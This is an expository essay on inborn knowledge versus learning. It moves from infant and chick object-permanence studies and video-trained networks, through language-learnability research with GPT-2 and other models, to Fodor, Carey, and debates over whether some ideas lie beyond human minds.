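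In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether five-month-old infants know that a hidden object still exists. Each infant watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until the infant lost interest. The researchers then put a box in the screen's path. In one event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other, the screen swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. Infants looked longer at the second event, although they had already lost interest in that movement. The researchers concluded that the infants expected the box to remain behind the screen and stop it.

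Critics of such experiments reply that a long look can have simpler causes, such as a preference for a larger movement. Researchers can test these explanations, for example by showing the same movements with the box out of the way. It is harder to rule out learning, because five-month-olds have spent well over a thousand hours awake and nobody can raise a baby without objects to find out what it would expect.

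### Chicks and networks that saw the same things

Justin Wood's laboratory controls everything newborn chicks see. The chicks hatch in darkness and live in a chamber where screens show a single virtual object. They become attached to it as they would to a mother, so researchers can see which screen they stay near to test whether they recognize it. In a 2013 study, Wood showed chicks an object only from a narrow range of angles for their first week. The chicks then recognized it from angles they had never seen.

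This could mean that chicks have inborn knowledge of how objects look from different sides, or that they learn it very quickly. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a chick moving around in it would see. They trained vision transformers on these pictures without labels, using a rule that made the networks' representations more similar for pictures close together in time, which usually show the same thing. The transformers then solved the same recognition problem as the chicks.

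The vision transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained needed many millions of photographs to do well, but they had to sort still images into thousands of kinds. The chicks had far fewer objects to recognize, and a continuous view of a turning object makes it clear which images show the same object. The comparison between chicks and networks is inexact because researchers obtained the networks' answers through a classifier trained on labeled examples, while the chicks had no labels. Still, it shows that a network can reach that level of performance from what a chick sees without a built-in model of three-dimensional objects.

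By contrast, Wood, Spelke and colleagues found in 2024 that chicks raised in a virtual world where objects never passed behind anything still passed tests of object permanence with hidden objects. Other chicks saw thousands of events in which an object went out of sight and reappeared somewhere else, and never saw a normal one. They still behaved as if an object stays where it disappears, just like chicks raised with normal events.

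A network trained only to predict what it sees would presumably learn to expect the jumps. The chicks' expectation was either fixed or so strong that thousands of counterexamples could not overturn it. Wood and colleagues conclude that it develops before hatching, so it cannot come from watching objects. Genes need not specify it completely, though, because the retina produces waves of activity before it receives any light, and a brain might learn something from those.

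### Intuitive physics from video

Chicks may have object permanence from the start, but that would not show that every learner must. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, asked whether a network could acquire such expectations from ordinary video. The team included Yann LeCun, who had argued against built-in knowledge in his debate with Marcus.

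The V-JEPA network has one part that turns video into an abstract description and another that predicts the description of a hidden part of the video from what is visible. Both parts learn together, without a built-in concept of objects. The researchers tested the network with a method used with infants, showing it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, that differed in a single event, such as whether a ball that rolled behind a screen reappeared. They measured surprise as the distance between the network's prediction and what came next, and the network passed if surprise was higher for the impossible video.

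V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on one test, IntPhys, but only 66% and 62% on two others. Guessing would give 50%. A network that predicted pixels and two large language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA matched or beat people on a separate set of IntPhys videos.

A slightly smaller version of the network was clearly better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had vanished or changed shape, but it showed no significant advantage when one object passed through another or when objects collided. The infants in the drawbridge experiment apparently expected a solid box to stop the screen, so the network was weakest on part of what is most important for Spelke's hypothesis to explain. Garrido and colleagues suggest several causes, including that objects seldom interact in the training videos and that the network processes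 only three or four seconds of video at a time.

They also found that a network trained on 128 hours of different videos scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. An infant sees much more than that in five months, but the network went through each video about 2,000 times, for a total equivalent to 30 years of video.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Their results support this for object permanence in simple scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test from some of the same researchers, soon made the broader claim look doubtful. Its scenes are more realistic, with moving cameras, shadows and natural obstacles, and most of the models tested did no better than chance.

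Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether the kind of video was the problem. They trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children, and compared it with other networks on the new test.

| Network | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
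| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same collection | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours from several collections | 52% |

People scored 96%. The third network had scored above 70% on every property of the original test, but what it had learned there did not carry over to more complicated scenes. Thousands of times more video did not help either, at least with this design.

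These results do not show that infants must have inborn knowledge of objects. The children wore their cameras for only about two hours a week and started at six months, when infants already pass some tests of object permanence. Su and colleagues also point out that children act as well as watch. When a child turns her head or pushes a cup, she knows she caused the change she sees, whereas a network trained on her video has to infer from the images alone whether the cup or the camera moved.

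## Which languages people and language models can learn

The longest-running argument about inborn limits on human learning concerns grammar. English speakers can turn "The judge and the spy will visit the banker" into "Who will the judge and the spy visit?", but nobody turns "The judge will visit the spy and the banker" into "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" McCoy and Griffiths (2023), who give this example in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, note that ordinary conversation rarely calls for the second question. Children therefore have little chance to find out that it is wrong, yet they all come to reject it.

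The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that the evidence a child gets fits many grammars, so something inborn must lead all children to the same one. Linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. The counting proof behind the No Free Lunch theorem supports the general form of the argument, since any finite evidence fits many rules. But the proof doesn't show that the inborn part is specific to language. An inborn general preference for short rules, or for connections between nearby words, could also narrow the choice.

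### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold formalized the problem of language learning in 1967. His learner hears grammatical sentences one at a time and eventually hears every sentence in the language, but it never gets examples of ungrammatical ones. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

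A small case shows why. Suppose the only word is *a*. The language L₁ contains just the sentence *a*, L₂ contains *a* and *aa*, L₃ adds *aaa*, and so on. L∞ contains every string of *a*'s. Suppose some learner could identify all of these languages. If we say *a* over and over, the learner must eventually guess L₁, since that might be the language. We then repeat *aa* until it guesses L₂, then *aaa* until it guesses L₃, and so on forever. Every string of *a*'s eventually comes up, so the language is L∞, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times. A learner that guesses L∞ from the start fails if the language is really L₃, because no sentence it hears will ever contradict its guess.

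Linguists have described grammar with classes of formal languages, such as the context-free languages, that include all the finite languages and many infinite ones. Gold's theorem therefore applies to these classes, and many people took it as support for an inborn grammar. But a smaller class may be learnable. If the only possibilities are L₁ to L₁₀₀ and L∞, a learner can guess the smallest language that fits until it hears a sentence of more than 100 words, then switch to L∞. Any finite class is learnable in Gold's sense, so a limit on the length of the grammars a child can remember would be enough, and that limit need not have anything to do with language.

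Gold's proof also relies on a speaker who chooses sentences to keep the learner from settling on a language. Suppose instead that speakers of L∞ produce a sentence of n words with probability 1/2ⁿ, so that one sentence in eight has more than three words. A learner that hears 50 sentences, none longer than three words, can then treat the absence of longer sentences as evidence against L∞, because speakers of L∞ would produce such a sample only about once in 800 times. James Horning proved in 1969 that a learner can use this kind of evidence to identify probabilistic context-free grammars, provided it starts with a prior over them. That prior is still an inductive bias, and the proof doesn't show that the learner would finish within a childhood.

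### Impossible languages

In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists call a language *impossible* if no child could acquire it as a native language. If a model learns such languages as readily as English, its success with English can't explain why human languages take the forms they do. Chomsky concluded that these models reveal nothing about the human capacity for language.

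Linguists don't agree on which languages are impossible. A common candidate is a language with rules that depend on counting words, such as always putting "not" after the third word of a sentence. The rules of real languages are thought to apply to phrases, however many words each phrase contains.

The best-known human evidence comes from brain scans. In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, and rules invented by altering those languages. Broca's area, a brain region long associated with grammar, became more active as the participants learned the real rules, but not as they learned the invented ones.

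However, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* points out that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. The scans suggest only that the brain handles the two kinds of rule differently, not that people cannot learn one of them. The participants were also adults who already spoke a language. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) notes that such experiments can't avoid the influence of people's own languages, and that exposing children only to an impossible language would be deeply unethical.

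### Training on altered English

Researchers can train a language model on an impossible language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mission*, using altered versions of a collection of English text. The table shows how some of their alterations change the sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." The model processes "bookshelf" as three tokens: "books", "he" and "lf".

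| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for each sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle within each group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Full reversal | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb ending replaced by a marker (S) four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

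Another version shuffled each whole sentence, using the same reordering for all sentences of the same length. Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks, small language models by current standards, on each version five times from random starting weights. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

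Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. Perplexity was highest for the random shuffle, followed by the shuffles that depended on sentence length. Shuffling within small groups raised perplexity less than shuffling within large ones, and unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout. Reversal and the delayed marker made much less difference. In a closer test of the marker, the networks predicted it best when it came immediately after the verb, but they also learned to predict it four words later.

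Kallini and colleagues think the networks favor English because it usually places words that help predict each other close together. Training to predict the next token tends to make a model rely on nearby words, and people may also favor nearby words because they process speech as it arrives.

Some of the gaps are weak evidence about learning, because even a perfect predictor would do worse on randomly shuffled text than on ordinary English. Ten different tokens can come in 3,628,800 orders, so a random order carries about 22 bits of uncertainty, or 2.2 bits per token, that no predictor can avoid. In ordinary English, the words largely determine their order. A reversible alteration, such as reversing each sentence, is a fairer test. Each reversed sentence corresponds to exactly one original and is equally probable, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on both, and any gap must come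 from the learner.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the languages GPT-2 found hard are just more complex or random, and that it learned several other impossible languages easily. The paper treats each of those successes as proof that the model is not a good account of human learning. That would follow if we knew children could not learn the same languages, but nobody has tested whether they can learn reversed English or a delayed marker.

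In 2025, Tim Hunter raised a different problem: Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. A model doesn't need to recognize phrases to learn the version with the marker immediately after the verb, so the networks may have done better on that version only because the marker was closer to the verb. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that Hunter's reanalysis leaves open whether models favor rules based on phrases over rules based on counting.

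### More languages and larger models

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (*Anything Goes?*, 2025) trained GPT-2 models on translations of the same sentences into 12 languages, with about 10 million words in the English version. In 11 of the languages, the natural version had a lower perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version at every stage of training. In Italian, a version with neighboring words swapped had a slightly lower perplexity than the natural one, though the difference could be due to chance.

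The perplexities of natural and impossible languages overlapped, however. Natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. Yang and colleagues also tested word orders that no known language uses for phrases like "these three red houses". Perplexity was not generally lower for the real orders, but the models did better on them in a separate test of generalization.

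Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a more negative result in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, which tested nine languages and six alterations of each. The natural version was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what coin tosses would give. It was easier than a version with neighboring tokens swapped in eight of the nine languages, but a fully reversed version was as easy as the natural one or easier in seven.

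Counting wins in this way gives a near-tie the same weight as a large difference, and many of the learning curves almost coincided. Near-ties are unsurprising for one of the six alterations, which only swapped the first and third tokens and so left most of a long sentence unchanged. But the small size of that change doesn't explain the results for full reversal, which conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. The two studies differed in the text they used, how they divided it into tokens, and how they changed the step size during training. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a reasonable measure of how easily a model learns a language shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

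Other work suggests that findings about which languages models learn easily are fragile. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2's final loss on reversed English was more than twice its loss on ordinary English, a much larger gap than Kallini and colleagues had found. However, this result came from a single training run for each version. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) found that starting with simpler sentences substantially changed which artificial languages seemed easier for a model to learn, so the order of the training data matters as well as the network.

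The alterations appear to affect larger models less. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity relative to the matching unaltered text.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
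| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Every other token first | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning than on grammar and can therefore master impossible languages. But the Llama and Qwen models had trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text before they saw any altered sentences. They may have learned to decode scrambled English into a language they knew, as an adult could. The experiment doesn't show that a large network starting from random weights would learn scrambled English as easily. The random shuffle cannot be decoded, which would explain why the largest model still had so much trouble with it.

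### Giving a network a chosen prior

These experiments try to infer a network's bias from what it learns easily. McCoy and Griffiths instead chose a bias, transferred it to a network and measured how much less data the network then needed. The final version of their study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

McCoy and Griffiths started from a learner described in *One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022). This learner builds definitions of artificial languages from a few basic operations and gives a higher prior probability to definitions that use fewer of them. For example, one definition combines "A", "one or more Cs" and "either F or B", which gives strings such as ACF and ACCB. McCoy and Griffiths drew 25,000 languages at random from a prior of this kind and used them for meta-learning, adjusting a network's starting weights so that it could learn a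 new language from a few examples.

They tested the network on 56 artificial languages. It needed about as few examples as Yang and Piantadosi's learner, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. It learned each language in at most five minutes, whereas Yang and Piantadosi's could take a week.

The advantage was much smaller for English. The 2023 version of the study reports that after training on 8.5 million words spoken by parents to their children, the network with the chosen bias reached a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the network with random starting weights. The bias helped more when data were scarce, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a much smaller network trained on a thirty-second of the text. It also helped with sentences that repeat a structure several times, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen",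 the kind of pattern it favored.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute that the network acquired a prior. They say it merely got good starting weights, and that the score McCoy and Griffiths used was too generous because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one of the languages, each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 *a*'s, the network had a perfect score, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 *a*'s. Yang and Piantadosi's learner found the rule itself, so it would be right for strings of any length.

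Extra training also made the network worse on new strings. The influence of starting weights can fade during training, whereas a prior counts against complicated hypotheses throughout learning. Good starting weights are still an inductive bias, and going from 16 to 38 is more than memorizing. The experiment shows that a suitable bias can greatly reduce the data a network needs, at least for simple artificial languages. It doesn't show that children have this bias, and McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that children acquired theirs by meta-learning.

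### How much language a child hears

The poverty of the stimulus is an argument about limited evidence, so the amount of data matters. Yang and colleagues estimate that a child hears 10 million words in the first two to five years. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, roughly a million times as much. These models therefore had far more opportunity than a child to learn grammar from examples.

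The BabyLM challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, has researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. At the rate Yang and colleagues give, a person would need 20 to 50 years to hear the larger amount. According to the organizers, the best entries in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. In the second year, the organizers found that entries trained with more computation tended to score higher, partly because a model can go through the same text many times. The third contest, in 2025, limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

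These results weaken the claim that a learner needs a built-in grammar to learn much from the number of words a child hears. They are less informative about learning from children's actual experience. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which extends the approach to other languages, reports that only 39% of the first BabyLM collections was language a child might encounter; the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) found no agreement on what a realistic collection would contain, and says researchers still debate how well the tests measure knowledge of grammar. Children also hear sounds instead of reading tokens, and can connect what they hear with what is happening around them.

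*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that when a model is trained on so little text, its results depend heavily on its design, starting weights and training method. A successful BabyLM entry therefore learns grammar from its data with the help of a bias that works for language. Its designers found that bias, often after trying many others, but they did not have to write any rules of grammar into the model.

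### What the two kinds of learner share

Nobody has shown that people and language models can learn the same set of languages. GPT-2 and adults in laboratory experiments can both learn a rule that counts words, but whether a child could acquire such a rule as part of a native language is unknown. Chomsky's argument is about the languages children can learn, and there is no ethical way to test whether children could learn most altered languages.

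There is better evidence that people and language models partly agree on which languages are harder to learn. Small networks usually have more trouble learning a language when words that belong together are far apart. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which both adults and children tend to make irregular input more regular, which would make shuffled word orders harder for them to learn. People also learn phrases more easily when the number and the adjective are on the same side of the noun, but GPT-2's perplexity did not separate word orders found in real languages from unused ones. Studies also disagree on whether GPT-2 learns English more easily forwards or backwards. Chomsky was wrong to say that such models have no preferences among languages, but the preferences found so far are too weak and too dependent on the training setup to explain why human languages are the way they are.

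## Whether some ideas are beyond human minds

Chomsky holds that the inborn capacity that lets children learn human languages also prevents them from learning other kinds of language, and he thinks the same is true of ideas. If so, there may be true theories that no human could understand. The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a related conclusion by asking how anyone could learn a new concept.

### Fodor's argument about learning concepts

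Fodor presented his argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and defended it in a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980. Piaget thought that children develop new concepts by forming hypotheses and correcting them. As *Fodor and the innateness of all (Basic) concepts* recounts, Fodor objected that this leaves out where the concepts in the hypotheses come from. His argument runs as follows:

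1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts it already has.
3. The correct hypothesis has to express the same thing as the concept the learner is trying to learn.
4. So a learner that can test the correct hypothesis can already express that concept, and learning never adds to what a mind can express.

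Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate this with a kind of experiment in which people see various shapes and work out which ones are "daxes". Suppose a dax is anything small or red. Someone can test that hypothesis only if she already has the concepts "small", "red" and "or". From the experiment, she learns that "dax" means "small or red", which is something she could already think. Fodor called this fixing a belief rather than acquiring a concept.

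How much this limits a mind depends on what it starts with. Suppose a mind has two yes-or-no concepts, A and B, and can combine them only with "and" and "or". It can express just four of the 16 possible functions: A, B, "A and B", and "A or B". In all four, changing an input from no to yes never changes the answer from yes to no. Exclusive-or, which means "A or B, and not both", changes from yes to no when the second input also becomes yes, so no amount of evidence could lead this mind to it. A second mind that also starts with "not" can express all 16 functions. Fodor's argument implies that the first mind could never learn "not" by testing hypotheses, but it doesn't show which of the two human minds start out like.

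Fodor's best-known claim, that even the concept of a carburetor is innate, needs the further premise that hardly any everyday words can be defined in simpler terms. In 1981 he defended this premise and concluded that nearly all everyday words must express basic concepts, which nobody can learn, though he added that he wasn't convinced himself. By 2008 he had dropped that premise and argued that nobody can learn even the concept "green or triangular", because stating the right hypothesis already requires it. Hilary Putnam replied to the earlier argument that evolution could not have anticipated every future invention. This makes Fodor's conclusion hard to believe but doesn't show which premise is false, and Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, argue that most earlier replies to Fodor failed.

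The first premise is open to doubt, because much learning does not seem to involve testing hypotheses. The rats that came to avoid a taste after becoming ill presumably didn't test a hypothesis about it, and gradient descent just adjusts weights. Rule and Piantadosi point out that this doesn't fully answer the argument. A network's possible weight settings are fixed before training, so training cannot widen the range of functions it can compute. Still, nobody would say that a network with random weights already has the concept of a cat because some other setting of its weights would recognize cats. Japola-DesVergnes (2013) makes a related objection, that Fodor's account of the mind implies innate mechanisms but not necessarily innate concepts.

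The remaining claim, that a learner cannot leave its own hypothesis space, is close to a truism. *Nativism, rationalism and empiricism* (2014), a post on a linguistics blog, quotes Chomsky's remark that it is important to see why a tautology matters as well as to recognize it as one. This one's importance depends on whether children ever acquire a concept that their original concepts could not express.

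### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey argued in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that people can learn concepts they could not previously represent, and that counting is an example. Two-year-olds often recite "one, two, three" like a nursery rhyme, but may hand over a handful of toys when asked for two. They learn to give one toy correctly, then some months later two, and later three. Usually between the ages of three and four, they realize that counting gives the right answer for larger numbers too.

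On Carey's account, infants start with one system that keeps track of about three objects exactly and another that estimates larger quantities roughly. Neither can represent exactly seven. A child first connects the words "one", "two" and "three" with small sets of objects held in memory. The later words in the counting list are still placeholders, which she can recite in order without knowing what they mean. She then notices that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one object, and extends this pattern to the rest of the list. Carey calls this process *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and says it produces a concept that neither original system could express.

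In 2006, Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected to an earlier version of Carey's account of how children come to understand the natural numbers. Suppose a child knows the words up to "ten". The pattern she has noticed fits the ordinary numbers, but it also fits a system that starts again after ten, as a clock does after twelve, so that "one" applies to eleven objects as well. To rule this out, she would have to assume that every number has a new one after it and that the series never loops back. But that is a large part of the understanding that Carey was supposed to explain.

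The objection shows that the child needs a bias toward the endless series, but a child can have that bias without already having the concept. Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman showed this in 2012 with a computer model that started with operations on small sets, a preference for short definitions, and the ability to write definitions that refer to themselves. From examples of number words, the model went through stages like those of children and then learned to count. It could also learn a number system that loops back when given examples of one.

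A follower of Fodor can reply that the model's starting operations could already express counting, much as Georges Rey replied to Carey in 2014. According to Rule and Piantadosi, Rey accepted that bootstrapping might expand the set of concepts a mind can actually use, but not the set it could express in principle. This defense preserves Fodor's conclusion but makes it much less interesting, since a child gains a great deal by learning to use a concept. Rule and Piantadosi add that people have limited memory and time, so a new concept built from old parts can let them think things they couldn't think before in practice. They also doubt that human minds have any expressive power left to gain in principle.

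### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky doubts that the range of human thought is so wide. He distinguishes problems, which people have the mental equipment to solve, from mysteries, which they don't. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) compares us to rats in a maze that requires a turn at each prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth and so on). Chomsky says that no amount of training would teach rats to run this maze, because they lack the concept of a prime number. The maze is a mystery for rats but not for us, and a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries easy.

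Fodor took a similar position in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a mind *epistemically bounded* if its structure keeps it from some truths, and thought that any plausible psychology would imply that human minds are bounded. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review in the London Review of Books, he considered whether we might be "smart in the wrong way" to understand consciousness.

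Chomsky cites no experiment with such a maze. A rat could presumably memorize the turns in a short one, so a proper test would need junctions the rat hadn't practiced on. Almost everyone would still expect rats to fail. The example does show that a mind can lack a concept that it can't learn through training, but it doesn't show that human minds lack any concept they need.

Chomsky argues from biology that some ideas are beyond human minds. The endowment that lets us grow arms and legs also prevents us from growing wings, and he argues that a mind without limits would have no scope either. He is partly right, since every learner needs an inductive bias, but a soft bias favors some ideas and need not exclude any. Having scope therefore implies that some ideas will be harder for us than others, but not that any are impossible. Tools can also overcome some biological limits. People fly in aircraft,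 and Chomsky himself notes that instruments let us match some of the navigational feats of ants and bees.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand questions about them, whereas people can at least state the questions whose answers are supposed to be beyond them. He also argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that if people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, some of those sentences may well express the answers.

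Neither point settles the matter. Infinitely many sentences can still leave something out, as Chomsky notes, since English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. A five-year-old may wonder what makes the sun shine without being able to follow the explanation, though she probably will be able to when she is older.

### McGinn on consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn tried to show that this problem is beyond us. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. His example is a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume thought ours were. Such a mind could notice that a gas's pressure rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could not understand the answer because it could never form the concept of an atom.

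McGinn believes that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how the brain produces consciousness. He considers the ways we might discover it:

- We can examine our own experience. But introspection shows us only our conscious states, not how they depend on the brain.
- We can observe the brain. But our senses present things in space, and McGinn cannot imagine any spatial property that would make the link to consciousness intelligible.
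- We can infer something unobserved from what we observe, as scientists did with molecules. But he thinks we form such concepts by extending what we perceive, as when we imagine a molecule as a very small object. Since physical observations need only physical explanations, this would never lead us to P.

He also argues that we could not grasp a general theory. Such a theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of navigating by echoes. To understand that explanation, we would need a concept of the experience, which he thinks only a creature with similar experiences could have.

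McGinn thinks the explanation of consciousness may be quite simple, and he does not conclude that consciousness is supernatural. In his view, bigger brains would not help our descendants find the explanation if they still formed concepts the way we do. Another kind of mind might find it easily, just as people can do arithmetic that armadillos can't.

The weak point is his account of how people form concepts. McGinn admits that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection, and he suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts without either might be able to solve the problem. But if people can already form some concepts this way, he needs to explain why they could not form the concept of P. He also treats introspection and observation of the brain separately, whereas researchers can compare people's reports with their brain activity and look for a theory that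 covers both. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that McGinn offers an intuition rather than a proper argument. That is a little harsh, but some of the main steps in the 1989 paper do depend on what readers can imagine.

### Theories that are true but hard to grasp

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with being able to produce one but never finding it intuitive.

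| Can people state the true theory? | What can they grasp intuitively? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The earth moves round the sun |
| Yes | Not the true theory | A particle can be in two places at once |
| No | A false theory | The mind is a separate substance, if McGinn is right |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone told it to them | How the brain produces consciousness, if McGinn is right |

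Quantum mechanics describes particles accurately, even if nobody can picture what its equations represent. The same might be true of a theory of consciousness. McGinn's feeling that no property of the brain could remove the mystery would then be evidence about our intuitions, not about what science can discover.

Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they haven't shown that the human mind can understand everything. Their criticism is strongest against McGinn's claim that no observable property would satisfy us as an explanation, since an explanation can be correct without being satisfying. It is weaker against his claim that we could not form the concept of P, because people cannot state a theory using concepts they don't have.

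Intuitions can also change. Vlerick and Boudry quote Robert McCauley's reminder that people once found it just as hard to believe that the earth moves or that microscopic organisms can kill them. Dennett recommends thought experiments and similar devices to stretch intuition further.

Chomsky interprets the history of science differently. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something when they could explain it as a machine whose parts push against one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton considered absurd, but physicists kept the theory because it worked. Chomsky says they had lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories of it. McGinn's *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014) also takes mechanism as the basic standard of intelligibility, and allows that perhaps nothing in nature is fully intelligible to us. By this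 standard gravity is still a mystery, but Vlerick and Boudry would say that a physicist with a correct theory of gravity already has the kind of understanding that matters. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as understanding.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be understood. We do this by guessing at explanations and criticizing them, a process he thinks has no limit. If an alien could explain something we couldn't, he says, its advantage would have to be in speed or memory, because a general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, and we could make up the difference with better technology. He considers the claim that some part of nature would still be closed to us no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

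The last point doesn't work against McGinn, who says that an ordinary scientific explanation of consciousness exists but that we lack access to it. The argument from computers also has a gap, because someone could carry out the steps of an alien's program with pencil and paper, given enough time, without understanding what the program was about. Deutsch needs to show that people could understand the explanation, not just process it.

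Chomsky replies that an endless search for better explanations can still miss some of them, because something infinite can still have limits. The whole numbers, for example, go on forever but never include one half. So Deutsch's conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that inquiry can continue forever, though the example doesn't show that inquiry would actually miss anything.

### Writing, instruments and other people

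Deutsch's answer to limits on speed and memory is technology, and people have been extending their minds this way for thousands of years. Number words are an early example. In 2008, Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues studied the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã adults could match a row of objects with the same number of other objects while they could see the row, but they made more mistakes when they had to remember it. They seem to have understood what an exact match was, but they lacked a convenient way to keep track of an exact number once the objects were out of sight.

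Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but they can on paper, because the page stores the intermediate results. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that such aids can be part of the mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them, just as other people consult their memories. Philosophers disagree about whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind or just a tool. Using a tool can also increase what people can do without it. Practiced abacus users, for example, can calculate quickly by imagining one.

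Mathematics can represent things that nobody can picture. Each corner of an ordinary cube can be written as three digits, each 0 or 1, which gives eight corners. Each corner of a four-dimensional cube takes four digits, which gives 16. Each corner has four edges and each edge joins two corners, so there are 32 edges. Someone who works this out understands something about a four-dimensional cube that she could not have learned by picturing it.

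Instruments extend perception more directly. An infrared camera turns light we can't see into a picture we can see, but we still need suitable concepts to interpret it.

People can establish more with the help of others, though that help doesn't always expand what any one person can grasp. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Anyone can understand the result, but their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. In 1985, the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a similar problem, using a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done all the work or fully judged every part of it. Hardwig argued that either the group knows the result although no member does, or each member can know it by trusting the others.

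Some ideas become easier for individuals to understand after a community has worked them out. Calculus was once at the frontier of mathematics, and teenagers now learn it at school with better notation and a more convenient order of topics. But someone must first be able to form the relevant concepts. If McGinn is right that no human can form the concept of P, then no community of humans could form it either, however many members or written records it had.

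### Evidence about ideas nobody can think

Nobody can give an example of a thought that no human can think. We can only show that one way of thinking about something fails while another works. For example, people can calculate the properties of a four-dimensional cube even though they can't picture one. Limits of this kind are easy to demonstrate because people have already found a way around them.

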